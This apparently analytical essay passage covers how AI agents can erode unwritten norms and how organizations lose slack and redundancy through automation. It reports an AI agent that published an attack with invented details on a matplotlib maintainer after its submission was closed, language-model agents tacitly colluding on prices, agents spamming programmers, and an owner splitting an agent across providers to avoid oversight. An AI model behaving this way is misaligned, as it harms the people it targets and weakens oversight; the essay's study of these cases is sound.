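Then an AI assistant finds that it can best serve an undecided user by holding five tables. Its developer gives the same assistant to other customers, and soon ten parties hold five tables each. That leaves 50 tables for the other 70 parties. That evening, 60 parties go out to dinner, 20 stay at home, and 40 tables stand empty. Nobody has broken a rule, but the parties who missed out have learned that booking only one table puts them at a disadvantage, and some of them start booking five as well. Eventually the restaurants either replace the norm with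 a formal rule by demanding deposits, or abandon it by no longer taking bookings.

People exploited norms this way long before AI, but a single update can bring an assistant's trick to all its users, faster than a diner's trick would spread by word of mouth.

Whether other people follow someone who defects can depend on tiny differences between groups, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must defect before that person does. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 defects first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have defected. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would defect.

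The average threshold is 49.50 in the group that collapses and 49.51 in the group that holds. The two groups would look almost identical in a survey of how strongly people felt about the norm.

In this model, adding one agent that follows only the written rules to the group where the norm holds would eventually lead everyone to defect. The agent and the person with a threshold of 0 make two defectors, so the two people with a threshold of 2 join them, then the people at 3 and 4, and so on. Removing the agent afterwards wouldn't help, because each person would still see 99 others defecting. One owner could also deploy all the agents needed to start the collapse. If all 100 people had a threshold of 20, 19 agents would have no effect, but 20 would lead everyone to defect.

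The model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, that nobody gets punished, and that people count an agent as one of their own. But diners who learned that bots were hoarding tables might complain to the restaurants instead of copying the bots. The example therefore shows how a norm could collapse suddenly, not how likely that is.

### Searching for loopholes

AI might also find actions that the rules permit but nobody has noticed. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) compares the tax code with software. Both turn inputs into outputs by fixed steps, and both contain flaws, which in tax law are called loopholes. Mozilla used the Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and Schneier expects similar models to find many new loopholes in tax, environmental and food safety rules. He is confident that major investment banks are already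 looking for them in secret. A software company can fix a flaw in days, while a legislature usually takes years to amend a tax code, and the people who profit from a loophole can lobby against closing it.

This is a prediction, and Schneier offers no measured results for tax law. A programmer can see immediately whether an attack on a program works, but a taxpayer may not know for years whether a scheme will survive in court. Courts in many countries can also disregard a transaction whose only real purpose is to avoid tax, which gives an unwritten norm some legal force.

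*Detecting Tax Evasion* (2016), an earlier study by Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, used a much simpler kind of AI to simulate tax schemes involving partnerships and the audit policies meant to catch them. Its evolutionary algorithm kept the most successful candidates in each round and varied them. As the simulated auditors got better at catching one kind of scheme, other kinds replaced it, and the cycle kept repeating. The team tested its method on a known scheme, so the study doesn't show that AI can find new loopholes in a whole tax code.

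In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested language models on real laws. The title comes from software, where a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed it. A legal zero-day is a newly discovered flaw in existing law that causes serious disruption immediately, without a court case, and takes weeks or months to repair. Their main example is a clause in Australia's 1901 constitution that bars dual citizens from parliament. In 2017, it emerged that several members held a second citizenship, often unknowingly. The deputy prime minister had to leave his seat, the government's majority was at risk, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

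For the test, volunteer lawyers planted flaws in existing legislation. One lawyer slightly narrowed some definitions so that they still read naturally but the law allowed a range of conduct that people would expect it to forbid. Six models then searched for the flaws. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero, and the weakest succeeded in about 2 per cent. Sadler and Sherburn expect human experts would do much better.

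The lawyers had cut each law down to the sections needed to find the flaw, which made the task easier than searching a whole legal system. But they accepted only one answer for each puzzle, though real law might contain many flaws.

The models in that test are also more than a year old. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, the leading models now get about 55 per cent of questions fully correct. That benchmark covers legal research in general, so its scores aren't comparable with the puzzle scores, but current models may well do better on the puzzles than the ones tested.

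Lawmakers could run the same kind of search. Sadler and Sherburn asked the models to act as reviewers for the Australian office that drafts legislation and to find problems before a law took effect. A parliament that did this for every bill might close some loopholes before anyone used them, but it would not close those that legislators already know about and choose to keep. Schneier gives the example of carried interest, an American tax break that has survived several administrations' attempts to end it.

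### Agents in markets and online communities

Agents can also find a permitted but unwelcome strategy without being told to look for one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on language models set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than would be expected under competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions raised or lowered the prices.

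American competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it generally allows each firm to decide independently to keep its prices high. So the agents' conduct might have been legal. Human managers usually don't do the same, probably less because of a norm than because coordinating without talking is difficult, and AI could remove that kind of effort too.

Online communities depend more on manners than on written rules. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) complains that AI Village, a project whose AI agents pursue open-ended goals, spammed well-known open source programmers with time-wasting "acts of kindness". No rule forbids a kind message, and most people would be glad to get one from a stranger who took the trouble to write it.

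The best-documented case is a dispute in February 2026 over matplotlib, free charting software that people download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, gives his own account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had found a way to make the software slightly faster. He says he could have made the change in less time than he spent testing and describing it, but he left it as a "good first issue" so that a beginner could learn by doing it. Such tasks only help beginners if more capable contributors leave them alone.

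An agent called MJ Rathbun wrote and submitted the change. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent published a long post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included invented details. The agent argued there that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. That would be reasonable if faster code were the only aim, but Shambaugh had left the task undone to help a beginner learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

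The agent's submission broke Matplotlib's written policy that a person who understood the change had to be involved. Its attack on Shambaugh was closer to a breach of an unwritten norm. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and shared its instructions, which Shambaugh reproduces. The owner had told it not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information, then added, "Everything else is fair game." The owner therefore relied almost entirely on the agent's grasp of ordinary decency, while also telling it not to back down when it was right.

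The owner faced few of the usual restraints. The owner reported giving the agent little supervision and replies of five to ten words, and using models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh, who works under his real name, was much more exposed. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Public criticism normally helps protect norms, but here people criticized the person upholding one.

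Nobody has verified the owner's story. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Willison points out that an owner could easily prompt an agent to write such a post. If that happened, the case is weaker evidence of how agents behave by themselves, but it still shows how an owner can use an agent to attack someone without risking their own reputation.

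Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bans agents from interacting directly with the project and says maintainers will close AI-generated submissions for "good first issues". The project already had an AI policy, so the dispute may not be the reason for this wording. Some projects have gone further. According to Telerik's *Is AI Overwhelming Open Source?*, the drawing program tldraw automatically closes all code submissions from outsiders because so many AI-generated ones were poor, and GitHub now lets any project restrict or switch off submissions. Such projects are replacing the custom of considering anybody's code with formal limits, partly because reviewers face so many submissions.

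### Whether agents have to be rule-literal

Agents that break written rules are a different problem. Aithos Research Foundation's *Aithos LARA* (2026) reported that none of the main AI models complied acceptably with the European Union's AI Act and privacy law. Better enforcement or training might fix that, but an agent that obeyed every law could still book five tables.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback can never be governed by norms. On this view, a system governed by a norm has to treat some actions as forbidden, whatever the benefit, and has to stop when it is about to take one. But training on human feedback combines everything people value into a single score. If accuracy adds 100 points and pleasing the user can add 101, a system that maximizes the score will sacrifice accuracy when it can't do both. A larger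 penalty for inaccuracy only increases the number of points needed to outweigh it. Sarma sees evidence for this in jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its training taught it to refuse.

The argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. One weakness is that the score shapes a model during training, but the model doesn't normally recalculate it when answering a user. It produces text from habits learned in training, which can include refusing or stopping. Sarma replies that a trained refusal is only a strong preference, which enough pressure can overcome.

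That may be true, but people also break norms under enough pressure, and many norms survive. The restaurants in the example only need most diners to refrain from booking a second table most of the time. Sarma also says that no outside observation can prove that a system has the required inner structure. An agent could therefore behave considerately for years, which is what matters for the reserve, without meeting Sarma's standard.

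Language models seem to have learned many social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling and colleagues asked models to predict how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average human rating than any human participant's ratings were. But different models tended to make the same mistakes, so many agents could misjudge the same norm.

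A model that knows a norm won't necessarily follow it. In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), Pan, Chan and colleagues tested agents in 134 text adventure games and found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, though they could steer the agents towards less harmful choices. Commercial chatbots already observe some limits. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write an attack like the one on him if asked through their websites.

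Rathbun's apology, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, correctly listed the reasons for the maintainers' limits, including the work of reviewing code and the community's goals. So the agent could describe the norm, at least after people had explained it and criticized the agent for breaking it. It may have failed less because of limits in what the model could understand than because its instructions gave it little reason to check before acting.

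In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubted that designers could write a community's norms into a machine, because norms depend so much on the situation. Knocking over the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong if the patients considered the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI that could work out what the people around it would expect, as the worker does. Today's language models seem able to do at least part of this.

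An agent therefore doesn't have to follow only the written rules, but its owner may prefer one that does. The diner whose assistant holds five tables gets a better evening, while other people go without. A developer whose assistant booked only one table might lose customers to a rival, so restaurants or the law may need to support the norm of booking only one.

### The cost of writing norms down

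The obvious defence against agents that follow only the written rules is to write the norms down. This has advantages. Newcomers and outsiders can read a rule, but may learn about a custom only by breaking it. Some unwritten norms also deserve to disappear, such as a club's habit of turning away people from the wrong background. Agents can read rules too, and Shambaugh wrote his reply to Rathbun partly so that future agents would find it.

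But somebody has to draft and enforce each rule, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that more complicated contracts can lead to more disputes and more mistakes by courts. A rule also affects people who never abused the old freedom. A deposit stops the hoarders but turns away diners who can't spare the money. A new rule also has gaps. If the restaurants allowed only one booking per name, an assistant could use the names of its user's friends.

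Writing down part of a job can also turn that part into a proxy for the whole job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economic argument that teachers should get a fixed salary because rewarding test scores would draw their time away from goals such as creative problem-solving.

A formal penalty can even weaken the norm it was meant to support. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those centres roughly doubled, perhaps because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time and had no reason to feel guilty. When the centres dropped the fine about three months later, late pickups stayed high.

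This is some of the best evidence that an informal norm may not return after the formal rule that replaced it is removed. The result resembles a tipping point, but the researchers followed the centres for only a few weeks after the fine ended, so the norm might have recovered later. The fine was also small, and a larger one might have kept parents punctual while it lasted.

### Measuring restraint

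No one has a standard measure of how much restraint a community has left. The simplest signs are the length of its rulebook, the number of new rules each year, and the rates of appeals and disputes. If restaurants that never asked for deposits start to demand them, the norm of keeping reservations has probably weakened.

These figures are ambiguous, though. Rulebooks also grow when an activity becomes more complicated or when AI makes rules easier to draft. Appeals can rise because AI helps people write them, and disputes can fall because people have given up complaining. The share of disputes in which nobody broke a written rule would be more informative. If that share grew from a tenth to a half, people would be arguing more about conduct that only norms had prevented.

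A still better measure would be how often people take a permitted but unwelcome action when they could gain from it. The restaurants could pool their records and check how many parties hold several tables for the same evening. Matplotlib's maintainers could count how many beginner tasks go to experienced programmers or agents. Both groups would need figures from before agents became common and would have to watch for people who use several accounts to avoid detection.

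Developers could test their agents in a similar way before releasing them. They could put an assistant in a simulated town where it may book any number of tables, then gradually increase how much its user gains from each extra booking. Only some test runs would mention the other diners. The results would show how much the user had to gain before the assistant stopped limiting its bookings, and whether it considered other people without a reminder. The developers could then give human volunteers the same choices and compare their decisions with the assistant's.

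## Redundancy and slack in organizations

Slack is spare capacity, such as the extra tables that let a restaurant put up with a few diners who book more than they need. Redundancy is a second way to do the same job, such as a paper reservations book for when the booking system goes down. An organization can have either without the other. A hospital with 30 empty beds and a single oxygen supply has slack, but one broken pipe could cause an emergency. If it had two oxygen supplies and no empty beds, it would have redundancy but nowhere to put an extra patient.

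A hospital's spare beds and backup oxygen supply look like waste on an ordinary day, when the beds are empty and the main supply is enough. A system set to minimize costs will remove both unless somebody also makes it account for the harm a shortage would cause.

### The price of each cut

Suppose the number of beds a hospital needs on its busiest night each winter follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. These numbers are illustrative.

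| Beds | Chance of a shortage in one winter | Roughly one winter in | Chance of ten winters without a shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 0.1% | 740 | 99% |
| 120 | 2.3% | 44 | 79% |
| 110 | 15.9% | 6 | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 2 | 0.1% |

Each cut of ten beds saves the same amount of money, but cutting from 130 to 120 adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a shortage, while cutting from 120 to 110 adds nearly 14. A system that counted only the savings would rate the two cuts equally.

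The hospital shouldn't necessarily keep 130 beds. It would need the 130th bed about once in 740 winters, so that bed is worth keeping only if being one bed short costs more than 740 times as much as maintaining a bed for a year. At 120 beds, the threshold is 44 times. A restaurant's spare table would never meet that threshold, but a hospital's spare bed could, because patients might die in a corridor without it. An optimizer given the true cost of a shortage would therefore keep some slack.

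Past results are little help in judging whether a cut was safe. A manager who cuts beds from 130 to 120 will probably have ten winters without a shortage and a decade of savings. Even at 110 beds, there is a 42 per cent chance of five such winters in a row, by which time the manager may have moved to another job. It would take about 130 winters without a shortage to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk was below 2.3 per cent.

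The bell curve is also a guess. If the true standard deviation were 12, the risk with 130 beds would be 0.6 per cent, more than four times as high, and ten winters of records are too few to reliably distinguish 12 from 10. Epidemics also make extreme demand more common than a bell curve predicts.

### Slack that people hide

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March defined organizational slack as the difference between a firm's total resources and the payments it must make to keep the people it depends on. Their examples included unnecessarily high wages and unnecessarily low prices. Standard economic theory assumed that a firm in equilibrium would have no slack, but Cyert and March argued that slack keeps a firm stable because the firm can build it up in good years and reduce it in bad ones without cutting essential work.

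The sociologist Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes slack as a partly hidden reserve that lets people escape the constraints managers put on them. Suppose a nurse reports that a task takes an hour when it takes 50 minutes. She may spend the extra ten minutes drinking coffee, but she is also available if a patient collapses. An AI scheduler with accurate timings could fill those ten minutes with other tasks on every ward, and the hospital's records would show the gain in efficiency but not the loss of spare time for emergencies.

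Some hidden slack is waste. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if staff had to spend a tenth of their time on unrelated work, or if the department lost a tenth of its budget. Innovation was highest in departments with moderate slack (an inverted U). They argued that slack gives people room to experiment but also weakens the discipline that stops bad projects.

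The study covers only two companies and relies on managers' own judgements. Later research has found positive, negative and curved relationships between slack and innovation. The study also does not measure how much slack a department needs to survive a shock, which could be more or less than the amount best for new ideas.

### Backups that add risk

Redundancy protects an organization only if the backup doesn't fail at the same time as the main system. Suppose a firm uses one AI supplier and keeps another in reserve, and each is down on 1 per cent of days. If their outages are unrelated, the firm will lose both on the same day about once in 27 years. If a tenth of each supplier's outages come from a shared cause, such as a cloud company that both rent computers from, this will happen about once every two and a half years. These figures are made up, but they show why it matters whether two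 suppliers are separate. Correlated errors similarly reduce the value of asking several AI models.

Backups can also cause failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices make complicated systems more complicated, and so create new ways for them to fail. One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966 after a piece of metal that the designers had added late to make the reactor safer came loose and blocked the coolant. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) likewise argues that engineered and biological systems become complex mainly because complexity makes them robust, but that it can also make them fragile in new ways.

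Amazon's cloud service had a failure of this kind in October 2025. According to Amazon, it ran three independent copies of a program that updated the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy ran late and installed an outdated list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand. Many other services depended on the database, and the disruption lasted most of a day. With only one copy of the program, this collision couldn't have happened, though other failures would have been more likely.

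*Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes a related danger, in which a system tuned to cope with expected shocks becomes fragile to others. In its model forest, sparks land more often in some places. A designer who cuts firebreaks in those places can keep most of the trees and still contain the usual fires. If sparks begin to land elsewhere, where there are no firebreaks, the forest can burn badly. Similarly, an AI scheduler that learned from ten years of hospital records might staff the wards well for winter flu but leave too few nurses for an unprecedented summer heatwave.

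### Job cuts and the reasons employers give

The most visible sign that AI might be reducing slack is the number of job cuts that employers attribute to it. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers attributed almost 40 per cent of the cuts announced in May 2026 to AI, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*. In August they attributed 3,462 of 52,881 cuts to it, less than 7 per cent, according to Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026). By November the share had risen to 28 per cent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

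AI can't have become much less capable between May and August. A few large employers can probably dominate a month's figures, and each chooses which reason to announce. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers cited by iG's *Demissões na conta da IA* (2026), 59 per cent said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people took it better than financial problems. Total cuts from January to November were also down 41 per cent from last year, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

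Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute told *The Irish Times* (*Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?*, 2026) that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating a lot of work, and that many were trying to impress investors. But a *Financial Times* analysis cited in the same article found that fewer than half of the announcements raised the company's share price the next day.

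Surveys that ask firms about AI's effects are better evidence than announcements. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the service firms surveyed now use AI. Among the AI users, only 4 per cent of service firms and no manufacturers reported layoffs because of it, by Realtid's account, but about 15 per cent of service firms had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. A firm that stops replacing people who leave can lose its slack without announcing a cut. The survey covers only one region, though, and firms may not know what they would have done without AI.

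Even a job cut that AI caused may not reduce slack. If AI does a third of a department's work and a third of the staff leave, those who remain are no busier than before. Slack falls when people leave before the tool can do their work. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000, saying that smaller teams with AI tools could do more. iG points out that such announcements don't specify which tasks AI had already taken over. João Paulo Batistella, a technology executive whom iG quotes, suggests tracking deadlines, customer complaints and overtime after a cut. Overtime probably rises first, since staff can hide a shortage for months by working longer hours.

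### Companies that hired people back

Some companies have found that they cut too much. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, equivalent to the work of 700 people. In 2025 it began hiring human agents again, and its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far. Ford is a less clear example. It said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after AI quality-control tools fell short. But IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford never said it had dismissed all of them because of AI.

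The same article reports a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half. About a third said their organization had eliminated a role or let somebody go mainly because of AI or automation, then hired for that role again. Of these, 40 per cent said AI couldn't replace the person's knowledge of the organization, and 38 per cent said the technology needed more human oversight than expected. Robert Half makes money when companies hire, and a manager in a company of 50,000 could answer yes because of a single post.

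People Matters reports an even less plausible figure from SHL, a company that sells recruitment tests. Nearly one in five American workers in its survey said they had been laid off or replaced by AI and then asked to return. Across the whole workforce, that would be tens of millions of people, but The Irish Times reports just over 180,000 job losses that employers have publicly linked to AI since May 2023. Some employers do ask workers they cut because of AI to return, but nobody has a good estimate of how common this is.

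SHL's survey suggests that organizations can rebuild this kind of slack by rehiring former employees. Only 6.6 per cent of the American workers surveyed said they would refuse to return to a former employer under any circumstances, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise. Rehiring is also too slow to help with a sudden shock, because a company that suddenly needs 50 more people in an emergency can't wait for them to serve out their notice elsewhere.

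### Manual fallbacks and shared suppliers

The people who leave may be the only ones who can do the job without the software. Little systematic evidence exists on how often organizations give up their manual fallback when they adopt AI, but they have done it with earlier technology. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars once satellite positioning was reliable. It brought the lessons back in 2015 because it worried that an enemy could disrupt the satellites.

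An organization without a manual fallback depends on its supplier, and many organizations share the same few suppliers. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three AI model providers accounted for 44 per cent of all model providers named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of all cloud providers named. A firm that buys AI models from two companies might therefore still depend on one cloud provider.

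In June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of the computers that run OpenAI's models, and ChatGPT worked poorly or not at all for much of a day. Someone who used it to draft letters could open a rival's chatbot, but a company that had built its customer service on OpenAI's models could switch only if it had already connected and tested another supplier's models.

Even a second AI supplier may not have helped in November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, made the ChatGPT and Claude websites unavailable to many users. An oversized file had crashed part of Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare reported that customers already logged in to its control panel could still change their settings, but most others couldn't log in because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had also failed. Some customers therefore couldn't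 reach the settings they needed to route their traffic around Cloudflare.

These outages show that many organizations can lose a service at once, and each task that moves to AI adds to the work such an outage would interrupt. Neither job cuts nor an AI system's judgement caused any of these outages.

### Whether AI makes spare capacity cheap

AI could also give organizations more slack than they have ever had. A call centre has to pay idle workers, but AI suppliers mostly charge by use, so a company pays little for capacity it doesn't need yet. If twice as many customers contacted Klarna one morning, it could rent more computing power within minutes, whereas training another 700 people would take weeks. Redundancy gets cheaper too. A small charity that could never afford a second team of translators on standby can keep an account with a second AI supplier for almost nothing.

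How much slack an organization gains from AI depends on what it does with the labor it saves. Suppose 50 clerks can handle 100 applications a day, about as many as arrive, and an AI tool doubles what each clerk can do. If the office keeps all 50, it can handle 200 applications on a busy day, and it can still handle the usual 100 by hand if the tool fails. If it lets 25 clerks go, it has no spare capacity on a normal day and can handle only 50 applications during an outage, half as many as it could before it adopted AI. The outage figures generously assume that the clerks can still work as fast by hand as they used to.

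Rented capacity may also be unavailable when everyone wants it. During Amazon's outage, machines that were already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones. Customers who had planned to rent extra capacity when they needed it therefore lost their slack, unlike those who had paid to keep idle machines running. AI adds slack only for work it can finish by itself, because renting more computing power doesn't help people review and decide more of the remaining cases.

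### Measuring slack and testing backups

The simplest measure is the spare-capacity ratio. A hospital with 120 beds that needs 100 on average has 20 per cent to spare. But the ratio doesn't account for how much demand varies. If the standard deviation of demand were 5 beds instead of 10, the hospital would run out of beds about once in 30,000 winters instead of once in 44. The ratio can also overstate spare capacity by counting beds that have no nurse to staff them.

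The most useful measure of redundancy is how long an organization takes to switch to its backup, compared with how long it can manage without either system. A bank that can process payments by hand for two days but needs three weeks to move to another AI supplier has no usable backup, even if its contracts provide for one.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose that organizations estimate such things before they automate a job. Their protocol, developed at a research laboratory of the bank Santander, gives each job a resilience risk from 0 to 1. The score combines three parts:

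- whether people could do the job manually, and how long the organization could tolerate an interruption (35 per cent);
- how well the system detects new kinds of threat and how often it refers cases to people (35 per cent);
- how many other automated systems depend on the job (30 per cent).

A score of 0.70 or more means that a person should keep the job. In the protocol's own example, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback, poor detection of new threats and three dependent systems scores only about 0.61, so it could be automated. A separate check on regulatory risk would still require a person to supervise a similar job in Britain. The weights come from discussions among the bank's researchers, and there is no data yet on whether jobs with high scores go on to cause trouble. The protocol is most useful as a list of questions that a cost calculation leaves out.

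A failover drill, in which an organization deliberately switches off its main system and runs on the backup, gives much better evidence. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted its main database, and the company discovered that none of its five backup methods was working properly. It recovered most of the data only because the engineer had happened to make a copy six hours earlier. A drill would have revealed the backup failures that an inventory would have missed. Netflix went further with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, so that engineers are at their desks when weaknesses appear.

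Drills can still mislead. A backup that works on a quiet Sunday may fail on a busy Monday, and staff who know when a drill is coming can prepare for it. Switching off a hospital's systems also puts patients at risk, so hospitals may have to test one ward at a time.

Financial regulators have done the most to make such tests compulsory. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires most financial firms to test their continuity plans every year, including the switch from main systems to backups. It also lets European supervisors inspect technology suppliers they consider critical. The supervisors' first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. In Britain, suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical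 must test whether they could maintain their services during severe disruption.

If banks test their backups separately, though, they can all pass and some can still lose service when they all need backup at the same time. Suppose ten banks use the same AI supplier and the same backup. Each needs 100 units of computing power, and the backup supplier has 300 to spare. Each bank's drill would succeed, but if the main supplier failed, the backup could serve only three of them. A supervisor could discover this by asking each bank to name its backup and adding up what they would need, or by having all the banks switch to their backups on the same day.

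## Whether AI can replace what is lost

The banks in that example need a backup, but it doesn't have to be human. If another machine can do the same work, a society could lose a skill or spare staff and be no worse off.

### The case for letting reserves go

Societies have dropped many skills with little regret. Few people can now spin yarn by hand or work out a square root on paper. Calculators took over most everyday arithmetic decades ago, and people can spend the time they save learning something more useful.

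Keeping an unused ability also takes time from other work. In the radiology example, ten hours of practice a week reduced the department's output by 40 reports, or about 2,000 a year. Without practice, the department can complete about 80 reports a day with the tool, assuming a five-day week. A tool that failed on two days a year would put only 160 reports at risk, so a manager could reasonably stop the practice and let those 160 patients wait. However, this illustrative calculation covers only outages, and practice may also help radiologists catch the tool's errors on ordinary days.

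AI now matches or exceeds people on many tests. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) expressed AI models' scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law as fractions of the scores they took as expert level, capped at 1. The average rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 in March 2023 to 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and newer models are stronger. They treat these figures as upper limits because tests may overstate how well AI does real work. But automation has improved some real work. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, credits new cockpit technology with reducing the rate of fatal accidents.

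Satellite navigation is a less clear case. Park and colleagues cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who found that the more people relied on it over three years, the more their spatial memory declined. The follow-up covered only 13 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Most drivers could probably manage despite the decline, since they can follow road signs or ask for directions if their phone dies, but a warship's crew in the middle of an ocean can't do either.

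### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists have had a similar dispute about nature. Anderson explains in *Sustainability* that supporters of weak sustainability think technology can replace natural resources, so a society only has to maintain its total capital. Supporters of strong sustainability think that technology and natural resources work together, and that whichever is scarce limits what people can produce. For example, a better boat can make up for a moderate fall in fish numbers, but not for the loss of all the fish.

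The economist Robert Solow gave a well-known defence of the weak view in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (1992). He argued that each generation should leave the next a general capacity to produce well-being rather than any particular thing, with rare exceptions. He counted education and skills as part of that capacity. On this view, a society may use up its oil if it leaves enough machines and knowledge in exchange. John Hartwick showed that a society's consumption need never fall if it invests all the net income from its exhaustible resources in other capital, provided that this capital can substitute easily enough for the resources.

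Solow acknowledged that proviso, saying that without it an economy would be like a watch that people can wind only once. He also made an exception for unique and irreplaceable assets, such as Yosemite National Park in California.

Even under weak sustainability, a firm that saves money by cutting practice has to invest the savings in something that can do the skill's job, such as a tested second supplier. If it pays the savings out as dividends, it has used up the reserve without replacing it. Working out how much to invest is harder than it is for oil, because a department's unaided skill has no market price. The skill also declines if nobody uses it, whereas oil left in the ground needs no upkeep.

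In *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, Neumayer (2025) argues that nobody can prove either side right, because the dispute depends on beliefs about future technology that no evidence can refute. People can test whether a particular tool can replace a particular skill today, but not whether it will still be able to in thirty years.

### How much the ease of substitution matters

Economists often describe substitution with a formula that has a constant elasticity. With equal weights on AI and human input, it is:

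Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A is AI input and H is human input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. AI input then rises to 10 while human input falls to 0.1. These values are not calibrated to any real job.

If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and output triples to (½√10 + ½√0.1)², or about 3. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the same change in inputs cuts output by 80 per cent to 1/(0.05 + 5), or about 0.2.

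| Elasticity (σ) | Output if human input falls to 0.1 | Output if human input stays at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, more AI would hardly help. Even with unlimited AI, output couldn't rise above 0.2 unless human input recovered.

An elasticity of 2 doesn't protect people from an outage, either. If AI input drops to zero, output is 0.25 where human input stayed at 1, but only 0.025 where human input had fallen to 0.1. The second workplace, which normally produces three times its original output, produces a fortieth of that original output during the outage.

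Nobody has measured this elasticity for any of the seven reserves, and it probably isn't constant. AI may replace a radiologist well on routine scans but poorly on rare diseases. An estimate based on ordinary weeks would then overstate how safe replacement is.

### When replacement is harmless

The loss of a reserve should do little harm if five conditions hold:

- AI can handle the reserve's rare uses as well as its routine ones.
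- AI keeps working when people need the backup.
- People can check the AI's work without the skill they have lost.
- They can rebuild the reserve in time if they turn out to need it.
- They keep their bargaining power and a say in decisions.

Calculators come close to meeting all five conditions. They do hard sums as reliably as easy ones, and when one breaks, the others still work. Anyone who can estimate will notice that 19 times 21 can't be 3,990, and an adult who has forgotten long division can relearn it in days. Calculator makers also have no influence over what people add up. But estimating is a skill, so calculators may be safe partly because schools still teach arithmetic.

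AI can be better than people at a job and still fail to replace their skill. Suppose an AI tool misreads 10 scans in 1,000 and a radiologist working alone misreads 30. A practised radiologist who checks the tool's work catches 8 of its 10 errors, so 2 remain. One who is out of practice catches only 2, so 8 remain. The tool makes a third as many errors as the radiologist, but losing the radiologist's skill still quadruples the errors that reach patients.

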